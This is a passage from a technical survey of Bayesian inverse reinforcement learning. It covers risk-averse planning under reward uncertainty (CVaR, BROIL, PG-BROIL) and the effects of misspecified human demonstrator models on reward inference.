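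Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function has its zero. If we measure returns in the route example relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 0 under every reward function, while the safe route is worth −5 with probability 0.9 and 25 with probability 0.1. The shortcut's mean is still higher by 2, but now its worst case and 10% CVaR are higher too. Demonstrations can't determine where the zero should be, because behaviour doesn't reveal the constant in a reward function.

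Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared three reference points. Fixing the value of the initial state at zero encourages the agent to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average training features encourages it to behave as it would have in training. The third adjusts for the total reward available across all trajectories. The average training features worked best, probably because the test environments resembled the training one. In a less familiar environment, another choice might be better.

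The main experiment used gridworlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. In the simpler versions, the agent's features identified the terrain. In the harder ones, each terrain type produced noisy 50-dimensional observations, and no feature marked lava. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 observations of grass, dirt and targets, either directly or by first training a terrain classifier.

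Agents that used inverse reward design entered lava in far fewer runs than agents that maximised the written reward. They also avoided most of the cells that looked like a target to only one of two sensors. The classifier version was much harder for all the methods, since a classifier that has never seen lava may label it as a target. The planner was chosen by comparing several on the two simpler tasks, so the results on those tasks may be somewhat too favourable.

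### Why the worst case is too crude

A planner that considers only the worst sample ignores how probable it is. Suppose the shortcut's bad outcome has a 1% probability. A set of 100 independent posterior samples includes it 63% of the time, and a set of 1,000 almost always does. Drawing more samples therefore makes the planner more cautious, even though the posterior hasn't changed. The shortcut's 10% CVaR is 7, so a planner using that measure would take it.

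Brown and Niekum showed that a worst-case measure can rank policies badly. They gave a learner one 100-step demonstration of safe driving and calculated two upper limits on the return that each of three other policies would lose. One is the worst case over all reward weights whose absolute values sum to one. The other is a 95% VaR calculated from posterior samples.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case limit on loss | VaR limit on loss |
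|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case measure ranks the safe driver last of the three. It puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration, and the safe driver's choice of lane differed more than the other drivers' collisions did. The posterior gives little probability to a reward that depends only on lanes, so the VaR ranks the policies correctly.

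### BROIL: a weighted sum of mean and CVaR

Brown and Niekum improved a policy's VaR by changing one action at a time, but finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid this difficulty by using CVaR. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

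where ψ is a measure of performance, such as the policy's expected return under *R*. An α of 0.9 corresponds to the worst tenth of the posterior. When λ is 1, BROIL plans for the mean reward, and when λ is 0, it considers only the tail.

The calculation relies on a formula that also works for a finite set of samples:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_\sigma\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\right).$$

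The best σ is roughly the VaR, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. If the shortcut returns −20 with probability 5% and 10 otherwise, the best σ is 10. The expected shortfall is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the CVaR is 10 − 1.5/0.1 = −5. This matches the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, which is half −20 and half 10.

BROIL describes a policy by its occupancies *u*(*s*, *a*), the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return under any sampled reward is then a weighted sum of the occupancies, *R*<sub>i</sub> · *u*. With *p*<sub>i</sub> as the probability of sample *i* and *z*<sub>i</sub> as its shortfall, the problem becomes a linear programme:

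$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\ \lambda\sum_i p_i\,R_i\cdot u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big),$$

where each *z*<sub>i</sub> must be at least σ − *R*<sub>i</sub> · *u* and neither *u* nor *z* can be negative. Further linear constraints ensure that the occupancies fit the starting states and the transition probabilities. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the probability of the action.

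On a laptop, the programme took about two minutes for a grid with 3,600 states. That doesn't include sampling the posterior, which usually takes much longer.

The resulting policy may be random, because randomising can spread risk. Suppose two shortcuts each return −20 under a different tenth of the posterior and 10 otherwise. Each shortcut alone has a 10% CVaR of −20. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected return of −5 under a fifth of the posterior, so the CVaR rises to −5. But each trip still has a one in ten chance of returning −20. BROIL protects the average return over many trips, which may not help someone who makes only one.

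### Protecting return or protecting against regret

The user must also decide whether to protect the policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's, which is called baseline regret in BROIL. Elsewhere, regret compares a policy with the optimal one. Subtracting the demonstrator's return gives the reward a natural reference point. For example, potential shaping changes the returns of both policies by the same amount if they start from the same states, so its effect cancels.

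Brown and colleagues compared the regret and return versions on a small grid with white and red cells. The only demonstration stayed on white, which suggested that red was worse but not by how much. From some starting states, the shortest way to the exit crossed red cells, and the policy for the mean reward took it. With λ at 0, the regret version avoided red completely. The return version still crossed one red cell, because some posterior samples penalized white cells too, and a long detour would then incur a large penalty.

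BROIL had a better mean and CVaR than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL, an earlier worst-case method. However, the evaluation scored all the policies on the same posterior samples that BROIL had used for planning. BROIL's policy is optimal for its own objective on those samples, so the comparison shows how much worse the other methods do on that objective, not how they would perform under a demonstrator's true reward.

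Another test used a prior without demonstrations. A factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and the cost of not replacing them had a low mean but a tail that grew as a machine aged. The policy that was optimal for the mean reward never replaced anything. With λ at 0 and the CVaR covering the worst 1%, BROIL always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes, at random, in younger ones. Random replacement makes sense for a factory with many machines, where the average cost matters more than the cost of any one machine.

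### The policy-gradient version

The linear programme needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Estimate the policy's return *v*<sub>i</sub> under each sampled reward function.
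3. Find the best σ by trying each of these returns.
4. Adjust the policy to increase its returns, giving extra weight to reward functions with *v*<sub>i</sub> ≤ σ.

The weight on each reward function is its probability times a multiplier, which is λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) in the tail and λ elsewhere. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.9, the multiplier is 5.5 in the tail and 0.5 elsewhere. The method can score the same trajectories under every reward function, so it needs no more experience of the environment than ordinary reinforcement learning.

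The printed formula can give the wrong weights when there are only a few candidate rewards. In the earlier example, the shortcut has a 5% chance of returning −20. The worst tenth of outcomes contains the two rewards in equal parts, so with λ at 0 they should have equal weight. But σ is 10, so the formula counts both rewards as entirely in the tail and gives the good one 19 times the weight of the bad one. This error becomes small with many samples that have different returns.

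Javed and colleagues report unstable training when λ is close to 0. In a navigation task with five candidate rewards, the policy trained with λ at 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than with λ at 0.2. They suspect that the abrupt cut-off at σ causes this instability, although a smooth measure of risk gave similar results.

They also tested PG-BROIL with posteriors from Bayesian REX. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border area, and it learned from three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average, while a policy trained on the posterior mean collected 1.6. The mean reward gave about as much for being in the permitted area as for collecting rubbish, so the robot could earn reward without collecting any. Many posterior samples penalised being in that area, which made this strategy risky.

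In a second task, no demonstration entered a certain region, and the region's inferred reward weight ranged from −1 to 1. When the region later lay between a robot arm and its goal, PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode inside the region, compared with 13.5 for the policy trained on the mean reward. PG-BROIL also spent slightly longer at the goal. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7.

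Javed and colleagues reported the rubbish and Boxing results for the best λ they tried, which favours PG-BROIL. λ was 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3 in the three tasks, so none of these values is an obvious default. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ by comparing scores.

### The 2026 test

In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared planning for the mean with planning for the 10% CVaR on their 100 random gridworlds. Each method planned with its own posterior, and the last two columns use ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Scores use the earlier scale, where 0 is random and 100 is optimal for the true reward, so scores under other rewards can exceed 100.

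| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Worst tenth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
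| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |

Planning for CVaR raised ValueWalk's worst-tenth score by 2.2 points and QVIRL's by 0.7. Both gains are small compared with the standard errors, though a grid-by-grid comparison might be more precise because the policies faced the same grids. QVIRL's mean return also fell by nearly 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its mean.

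They also write that caution lowered the mean return for all the methods, but AVRIL's mean return rose from 5.4 to 27.1. AVRIL's policy optimized for the mean reward did worse than a random policy under the true reward, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The gains may have been small because the risk was already spread out. The prior treated the states' rewards as independent, and the return was averaged over all starting states, so good surprises in some places could offset bad ones elsewhere. Caution made a clear difference in a smaller example from the same paper, where only one cell had an unknown reward. When the agent planned for the mean, it went through that cell, because going through had a Q-value of 8.0 and going around had 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations, the value of going through fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

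### The limits of caution

The bottom row of the table shows how much reward a cautious planner can give up. The policy that was actually best scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior because it passed through states the demonstrator hadn't visited. A planner using CVaR would reject it in favour of a policy that earned about three quarters as much.

Caution can also rule out unexpectedly good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Suppose a third route returns 4 with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. Its 10% CVaR is 4, so a planner that considers only CVaR chooses the safe route, which returns 5. Giving the mean a weight of just over 0.01 makes the planner choose the third route instead. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean works much worse here, scoring the third route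 at −494 because the possible 1,000 increases the standard deviation.

Language-model researchers use similar penalties. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) generates several responses and selects the one with the highest reward-model score after subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. This is meant to reject unusual responses with misleadingly high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* argues for modelling a full distribution over each response's reward and deriving the cautious score from that distribution, instead of choosing a rule for combining several reward models.

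An agent can ask the designer questions to resolve its uncertainty about the reward, rather than only acting cautiously. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those where the reward she writes next should reveal the most about what she wants. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines repeated queries with risk-averse planning, so the agent can act carefully until it has the answers. ActiveVaR also uses the unfavorable tail of the posterior to choose demonstrations.

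A more basic difficulty is that cautious planning depends on the part of the posterior that is hardest to estimate. In the route example, the shortcut has the better mean as long as the probability of the bad outcome is below 17%, but it has the better 10% CVaR only below 1.7%. A cautious learner must therefore tell a probability of 1% from one of 2%. In the factory test, the worst 1% of 2,000 samples was only 20 reward functions.

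The tail also depends on β, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. When Brown and Niekum's simulated demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, the VaR limits were highly accurate with β between 1 and 10. With β at 50, the true loss often exceeded the limit because the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices.

Finally, a planner can't guard against a reward function that the prior gives zero probability. If the features described terrain only by its colour, a weighted sum of them might be unable to penalise lava without also penalising harmless ground, and every posterior sample would then be wrong about one or the other. BROIL is robust only to the uncertainty that the learner represents, which is one reason Brown and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety.

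## When the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes

The posterior is an accurate measure of what the learner doesn't know only if demonstrators choose actions the way the likelihood assumes. Cautious planners, active learners and stopping rules all depend on this assumption. Real people misjudge how the world works, overlook options and discount the future inconsistently. If the likelihood doesn't account for this behavior, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward function and become more certain of it with further demonstrations.

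### Growing confidence in the wrong reward

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described what happens to a posterior when none of the candidate models is correct. Under mild conditions, it concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data, as measured by KL divergence. If *p* is the demonstrator's real distribution over actions, the expected log odds of reward *R*<sub>1</sub> against reward *R*<sub>2</sub> after *n* independent choices are

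$$n\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid R_2)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid R_1)\big)\right],$$

plus the prior log odds. When the model is right, the true reward has a divergence of zero and no other candidate can do better. When the model is wrong, a false reward may be closer.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state, and the first action is worth 1 more than the second. A bad habit makes the person take the second action 60% of the time. The learner assumes a β of 1 and considers two reward functions, under which the first action is worth 1 more or 1 less than the second. Each choice of the first action adds 1 to the log odds of the true reward, and each choice of the second subtracts 1. On average, a choice therefore moves the log odds by 0.2 towards the wrong reward. After fifty choices, the expected log odds are 10 in favour of the wrong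 reward, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

A small sample can still favour the true reward by chance. This would happen in about 6% of samples of fifty choices, and another 4% would be tied. With 500 choices, it would almost never happen.

Adding more candidate rewards would not help. If the learner allows any difference between the two actions, with a standard normal prior, fifty typical choices give a posterior centered around −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.28. The true difference of 1 is then about five standard deviations away, and after 5,000 choices it is 49 standard deviations away. The learner's predicted choice frequencies still become nearly perfect, because a difference of −0.41 implies the observed 60%, so testing the model on held-out choices in this state would not reveal the error.

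Lowering β delays the error but does not prevent it. With β at 0.1, the expected odds after fifty choices favor the wrong reward by only 2.7 to 1, but the learner would learn just as slowly from people who choose well.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The habit did so much damage because it made the worse action the more common one, which turns out to be a general boundary between harmful and harmless departures from the model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from each standard model still lead to the right answer. They consider a learner with unlimited data that settles on a reward under which its model reproduces the observed policy exactly. By Berk's result, a posterior does the same whenever such a reward exists, because that reward has zero divergence.

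An inferred reward can be judged by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A different β |
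| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A different weight on randomness |

A person who took the better action 51% of the time in the opening example would therefore lead a Boltzmann learner to the right policy, no matter why they chose the worse action the other 49% of the time. This guarantee requires a set of reward functions rich enough to reproduce any such policy. If the reward has only a few feature weights, there may be no exact match, and the closest candidate may have the wrong optimal policy.

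None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities under either standard. Skalse and Abate showed that even small errors of this kind can give dissimilar rewards, though a year earlier they had expected the rewards to be similar.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the two standards with a distance between reward functions. The calculation removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, then scales each reward to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and can be 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

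For any continuous model of the demonstrator, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can provably produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred reward functions. This happens because the demonstrator can be nearly indifferent between actions. If two actions have rewards of 1.01 and 1, a Boltzmann demonstrator with a β of 1 takes the first action 50.25% of the time. Swapping the rewards reverses the demonstrator's preference but only lowers that figure to 49.75%.

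This case is less serious than it sounds if the learner keeps a posterior. The learner would need about 60,000 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1 between those two rewards, and until then it would remain uncertain about which action is better. Choosing the wrong action would also lower the reward by only 0.01. The result matters more if the person's choices are nearly random for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar control panel, because the person may then care a great deal about the outcome.

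### A small error in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate also have negative results for the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If either is even slightly wrong, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is close to the distance between unrelated rewards.

The earlier walker chooses between a consolation prize of 8 now and a main prize of 10 one step later. At the walker's discount factor of 0.9, stepping into the corridor has a Q-value of 9. The learner is given the consolation prize's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. If *x* is the inferred reward for stepping in and *y* is the inferred main prize, every pair with *x* + 0.89*y* = 9 explains the walker's choices perfectly.

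An apprentice that plans with the correct discount factor values stepping in at *x* + 0.9*y*, which is 9 + 0.01*y*. If *y* is below −100, this value is less than 8, so the apprentice takes the consolation prize. For example, a reward of 178.1 for stepping in and −190 for the main prize fits the data perfectly but leads to the wrong choice.

Whether a Bayesian learner would infer such a reward depends on its prior. If *x* and *y* have independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 10, a main prize of −100 is about 14 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, even with unlimited data. With a prior standard deviation of 1,000, the posterior probability of a main prize below −100 is 44%. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward stays in the set. A prior has a similar but softer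 effect, because it can make reward functions improbable without excluding them.

### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it too begins with a worst case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that when actions are continuous, a model of the demonstrator that is almost exactly right in every state can still lead to a reward estimate whose squared error is more than half the maximum possible.

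Their construction depends on the particular data. Suppose the only observation is a driver pressing a pedal to a depth of 0.4, and drivers with one unusual reward function are a billion times as likely to press within a tiny interval around 0.4 as the standard model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, its total probability stays negligible, so the standard model is still nearly right. But the observed press is overwhelming evidence for the unusual reward function, and a learner using the standard model would miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. The construction also needs continuous actions, because an ordinary action among a few discrete ones cannot become a billion times as probable.

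Their positive result assumes that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward weights, under both the real and the assumed policy. This means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best. If θ\* is the list of true weights and θ̃ the maximum-likelihood estimate under the assumed model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real policy}\,\|\,\text{assumed policy})\big],$$

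with both policies evaluated at the true weights. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The opening example shows when this limit is useful. Suppose the learner considers differences between −1 and 1, and the person acts as if the first action were worth 0.5 less than it is. With unlimited data, the learner infers a difference of 0.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. The theorem limits the squared error to 0.37, so the learner is sure to identify the better action. A bias of 1.4 produces the original 60% preference for the second action. The limit is then 6.3, which gives no information because the squared error in this range cannot exceed 4.

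Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the divergence for particular biases. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.89 but the learner assumes 0.9. With four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 7.3 nats. In the opening example, a divergence of only 0.24 nats was enough to reverse the inferred preference.

In the gridworld experiments, the learner inferred the value of a goal from simulated demonstrators that either underestimated how often they would slip or valued near-term rewards too highly. In Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of the landing pad from demonstrators that misjudged the engines or had not finished training. In all these cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the policy the learner assumed.

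Ten people played Lunar Lander, and many crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models of the players, from near-optimal play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred reward.

This is encouraging, but every task had only one unknown number, so the learner couldn't confuse one feature of the reward with another. The series of human models was also designed to end with the correct one. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour have no guarantee of reaching the correct model, and correcting one bias might expose the effect of another.

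### What separates the two positions

The theorems are consistent because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, including those that are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour, while Hong and colleagues exclude these cases by assumption. For example, adding a constant to every reward leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so there is no curvature in that direction, *c* is zero and the limit is infinite. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only if any change to the reward parameters changes the action probabilities.

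Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward is rarely unique and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a navigation example that violates concavity. Skalse and Abate also object that the squared distance between weights can mislead, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together by that measure, while a reward and its double may be far apart. Their own distance scales all rewards to the same length, so it can treat a reversal between two almost equally good options as a complete failure.

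The positive result is more relevant when a few well-identified parameters describe the reward and the bias is small, while the negative results are more relevant when the reward function is flexible and the prior is weak.

Both positions concern the reward that a learner settles on, so they also apply to the centre of a posterior. If one reward fits best, the posterior and the maximum-likelihood estimate converge on it, but if several fit equally well, the posterior divides its probability among them according to the prior. Neither set of theorems establishes whether the credible intervals are wide enough. The 90% intervals reported in an earlier section contained the true reward about 90% of the time, but the simulated demonstrators there matched the model. If the posterior narrows around a wrong value, the share of intervals that contain the true reward falls towards zero.

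Hong and colleagues describe a similar pair of results about Bayesian inference in general. Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable if one measures the distance between models differently.

Villin and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which the expert behaves optimally for a slightly wrong reward that is the same in every environment. The apprentice's regret then has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while the other is proportional to the loss caused by the expert's own mistake and remains however many demonstrations there are. This is about the best result one could hope for, but many human biases don't appear in every environment. For example, a person who misjudges slippery floors behaves normally in a building without any.

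### A wrong rationality coefficient

An error in β is the least harmful kind of misspecification, because rescaling the rewards can compensate for it. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, which is why Skalse and Abate find that using a different β is harmless.

That argument requires unlimited data and the freedom to rescale the reward. A prior can remove this freedom, most simply by limiting the reward to a fixed list of candidates. Suppose the two candidate differences are again 1 and −1, the true β is 0.5, and the person takes the first action in six of ten choices. The correct odds favor the first candidate by 2.7 to 1, but a learner that assumes a β of 2 calculates odds of 55 to 1.

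A limit on the size of rewards can also distort trade-offs. Suppose a person with a β of 2 would give up 2 units of reward to avoid one hazard and 1 unit to avoid another. A learner that assumes a β of 0.5 needs penalties of 8 and 4 to explain the same choices. If its prior allows nothing above 4, it will infer that both hazards are equally bad.

Assuming the wrong β causes a subtler problem when some rewards are already known. Suppose the learner is given a detour's reward, −1, and has to infer the person's reward for walking through mud, which is −1.5. A person with a β of 0.5 walks through the mud 44% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 2 infers a reward of −1.125 for mud. It still ranks the original detour above mud, but it will wrongly choose mud over a new detour with a reward of −1.3.

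Villin and colleagues work out the loss caused by a wrong β for agents that value randomness as well as reward. The scale of the reward determines how much return these agents will give up for a more random policy. The loss grows roughly with the square of the relative error, so an error of 50% causes about 25 times as much loss as an error of 10%.

Putting a prior on β avoids choosing a single value. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this for groups of interacting agents and averages the likelihood over β before computing the reward posterior. This accounts for uncertainty about how reliable people are, but it doesn't help if their mistakes are all in the same direction, as in the opening example, where no positive β makes the true reward the better explanation.

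### Demonstrators who are still learning

Ramachandran and Amir assumed in 2007 that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured what happens when it does. Their simulated demonstrators started with no knowledge of the rewards in a slippery 5 × 5 grid and improved by Q-learning. Two cells each had a reward between 0 and 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%.

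When the observer treated these learners as Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with a fixed policy, the true reward had an average posterior probability of just over 4% after 181 trajectories. Treating a demonstrator with a fixed policy as a learner was about as harmful. The average doesn't show whether the posterior stayed spread out or concentrated on wrong rewards, but after so many trajectories the second is more likely.

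The early trajectories distorted the inferred reward the most, because a beginner's wandering looks like a preference for the places visited. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them.

An observer that accounts for the demonstrator's learning can do much better, even if it gets some details of that learning wrong. In another test, a parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how the demonstrators learned from delayed rewards. When its true value was 0.5, observers that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward an average probability of at least 20%.

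A learner can even reveal more than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, two actions each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows the choice makes no difference, so the expert's actions don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who likes apples and happens to get one will tend to repeat the action that produced it, which is evidence of the preference.

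The same effect can separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which an expert's behaviour in a single environment can never do. When Giles and Chan tested four such rewards, the probability of the true one approached 1 if the demonstrator was a learner with a β of 5, but did not change if the demonstrator was an expert. However, the observer knew exactly how the demonstrator learned and where its estimates started, which nobody knows about a real person.

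### Options the person never had

The normaliser in the Boltzmann likelihood sums over the options the person could have chosen, so the learner has to know what they were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. If the shopper sees only one packet, the purchase has a probability of 1 under every reward function and carries no information about the reward. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. If the learner considers only two reward functions, one that values the flashy packet 1 more than the cheaper one and one that values it 1 less, and β is 1, ten purchases multiply the odds in favour of the first by about 22,000.

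Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava. They varied which trajectories the person could choose from and which ones the robot believed were available. The table gives the average return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Negative numbers mean the error happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Best option open to the person | Average loss |
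|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options included | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options included | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row because the error usually didn't change the robot's policy, but the largest loss in the last row was 24.7. A large loss can occur when the person's choice is the best of a bad set but the worst of the options the robot assumes were available, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. In one case, the person had two poor paths to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava, and the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

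The first two rows mirror each other because of a result that Freedman and colleagues prove. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, the expected loss is exactly zero. This result does not cover a designer whose errors all go in one direction. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disastrous last case less likely.

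They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided both the lava and the goal would have been better. The robot's posterior became wider than it should have been, and the robot lost 0.666. A wrong model therefore doesn't always make a learner overconfident.

### Can behaviour separate reward from bias?

If a wrong model of the person is the problem, an obvious remedy is to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces the one from the other. In the opening example, all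 of these explanations predict that the person takes the second action 60% of the time:

| Planner | Value of the first action minus the second |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | −0.41 |
| The same, but undervalues the first action by 1.4 | 1 |
| Prefers worse actions, β = −1 | 0.41 |
| Ignores rewards and follows a habit | Anything |

The likelihoods are equal, so the data can't change the odds between these explanations, which depend only on the prior over planners and rewards. Demonstrations in other environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but they don't help here in general, because a planner that maximises the reward and one that minimises its negative behave identically in every environment.

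Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference points the wrong way:

1. Any planner and reward that explain a policy also determine it, so describing them can't take a much shorter program than describing the policy.
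2. Some absurd explanations take hardly any more than that. One says that the person has no preferences and follows the policy blindly. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.
3. A realistic explanation needs further details, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. It is therefore longer than the absurd ones.
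4. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The third step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments about the complexity of human judgement, and the fourth step doesn't depend on it. All the steps assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any explanation short.

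A learner therefore needs assumptions about how people's behavior relates to their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Every method in the earlier sections already makes such an assumption, so how far the method can be trusted depends on how good the assumption is. Requiring β to be positive rules out the planner that prefers worse actions, and with it the reversed reward.

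Economists who infer preferences from choices assume instead that people choose optimally but observe things that the researcher does not (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Under the usual assumptions about these hidden factors, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann model. A choice that looks like a mistake is then a good decision based on private information. For example, a person who takes the second action 60% of the time may know that it is often the better one, in which case the learner has no mistake to correct.

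### Learning the bias or assuming it

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to start from weak assumptions and learn the planner from data. They discuss an early version of a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that does this by representing the planner as a flexible network. The network either starts close to noisy rationality or trains on tasks with known rewards. Known rewards solve the problem because behaviour on those tasks shows the bias directly, provided that people have the same bias in the new task. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases is difficult without such prior knowledge.

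The other reply is to assume a specific kind of bias and infer only its strength. In 2015 work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. In the opening example, a learner that knew the person undervalued the first action, but not by how much, would still need a prior on the size of the bias. A test in which the two actions had known values would determine its size.

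Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Chan and colleagues that a demonstrator with a known type of irrationality can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. Similarly, the beginner with the apples revealed more than the expert, whose choices revealed nothing.

Recent robotics research builds specific limitations of the demonstrator into the likelihood. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) treats a demonstration as the output of a planner with limited ability to choose the steps of a task and plan the movements. Its hypotheses are short programs that describe what the demonstrator intends, including subgoals and the order of the steps.

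*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses demonstrators who attend to some features of a task and neglect others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget about the laptop underneath. An ordinary learner would conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. This method gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that careless behaviour near the laptop counts as only weak evidence about whether the laptop matters. The robot then asks for more demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features, and assigns those features a high coefficient in the new data. The method assumes that the same reward function underlies both sets of demonstrations.

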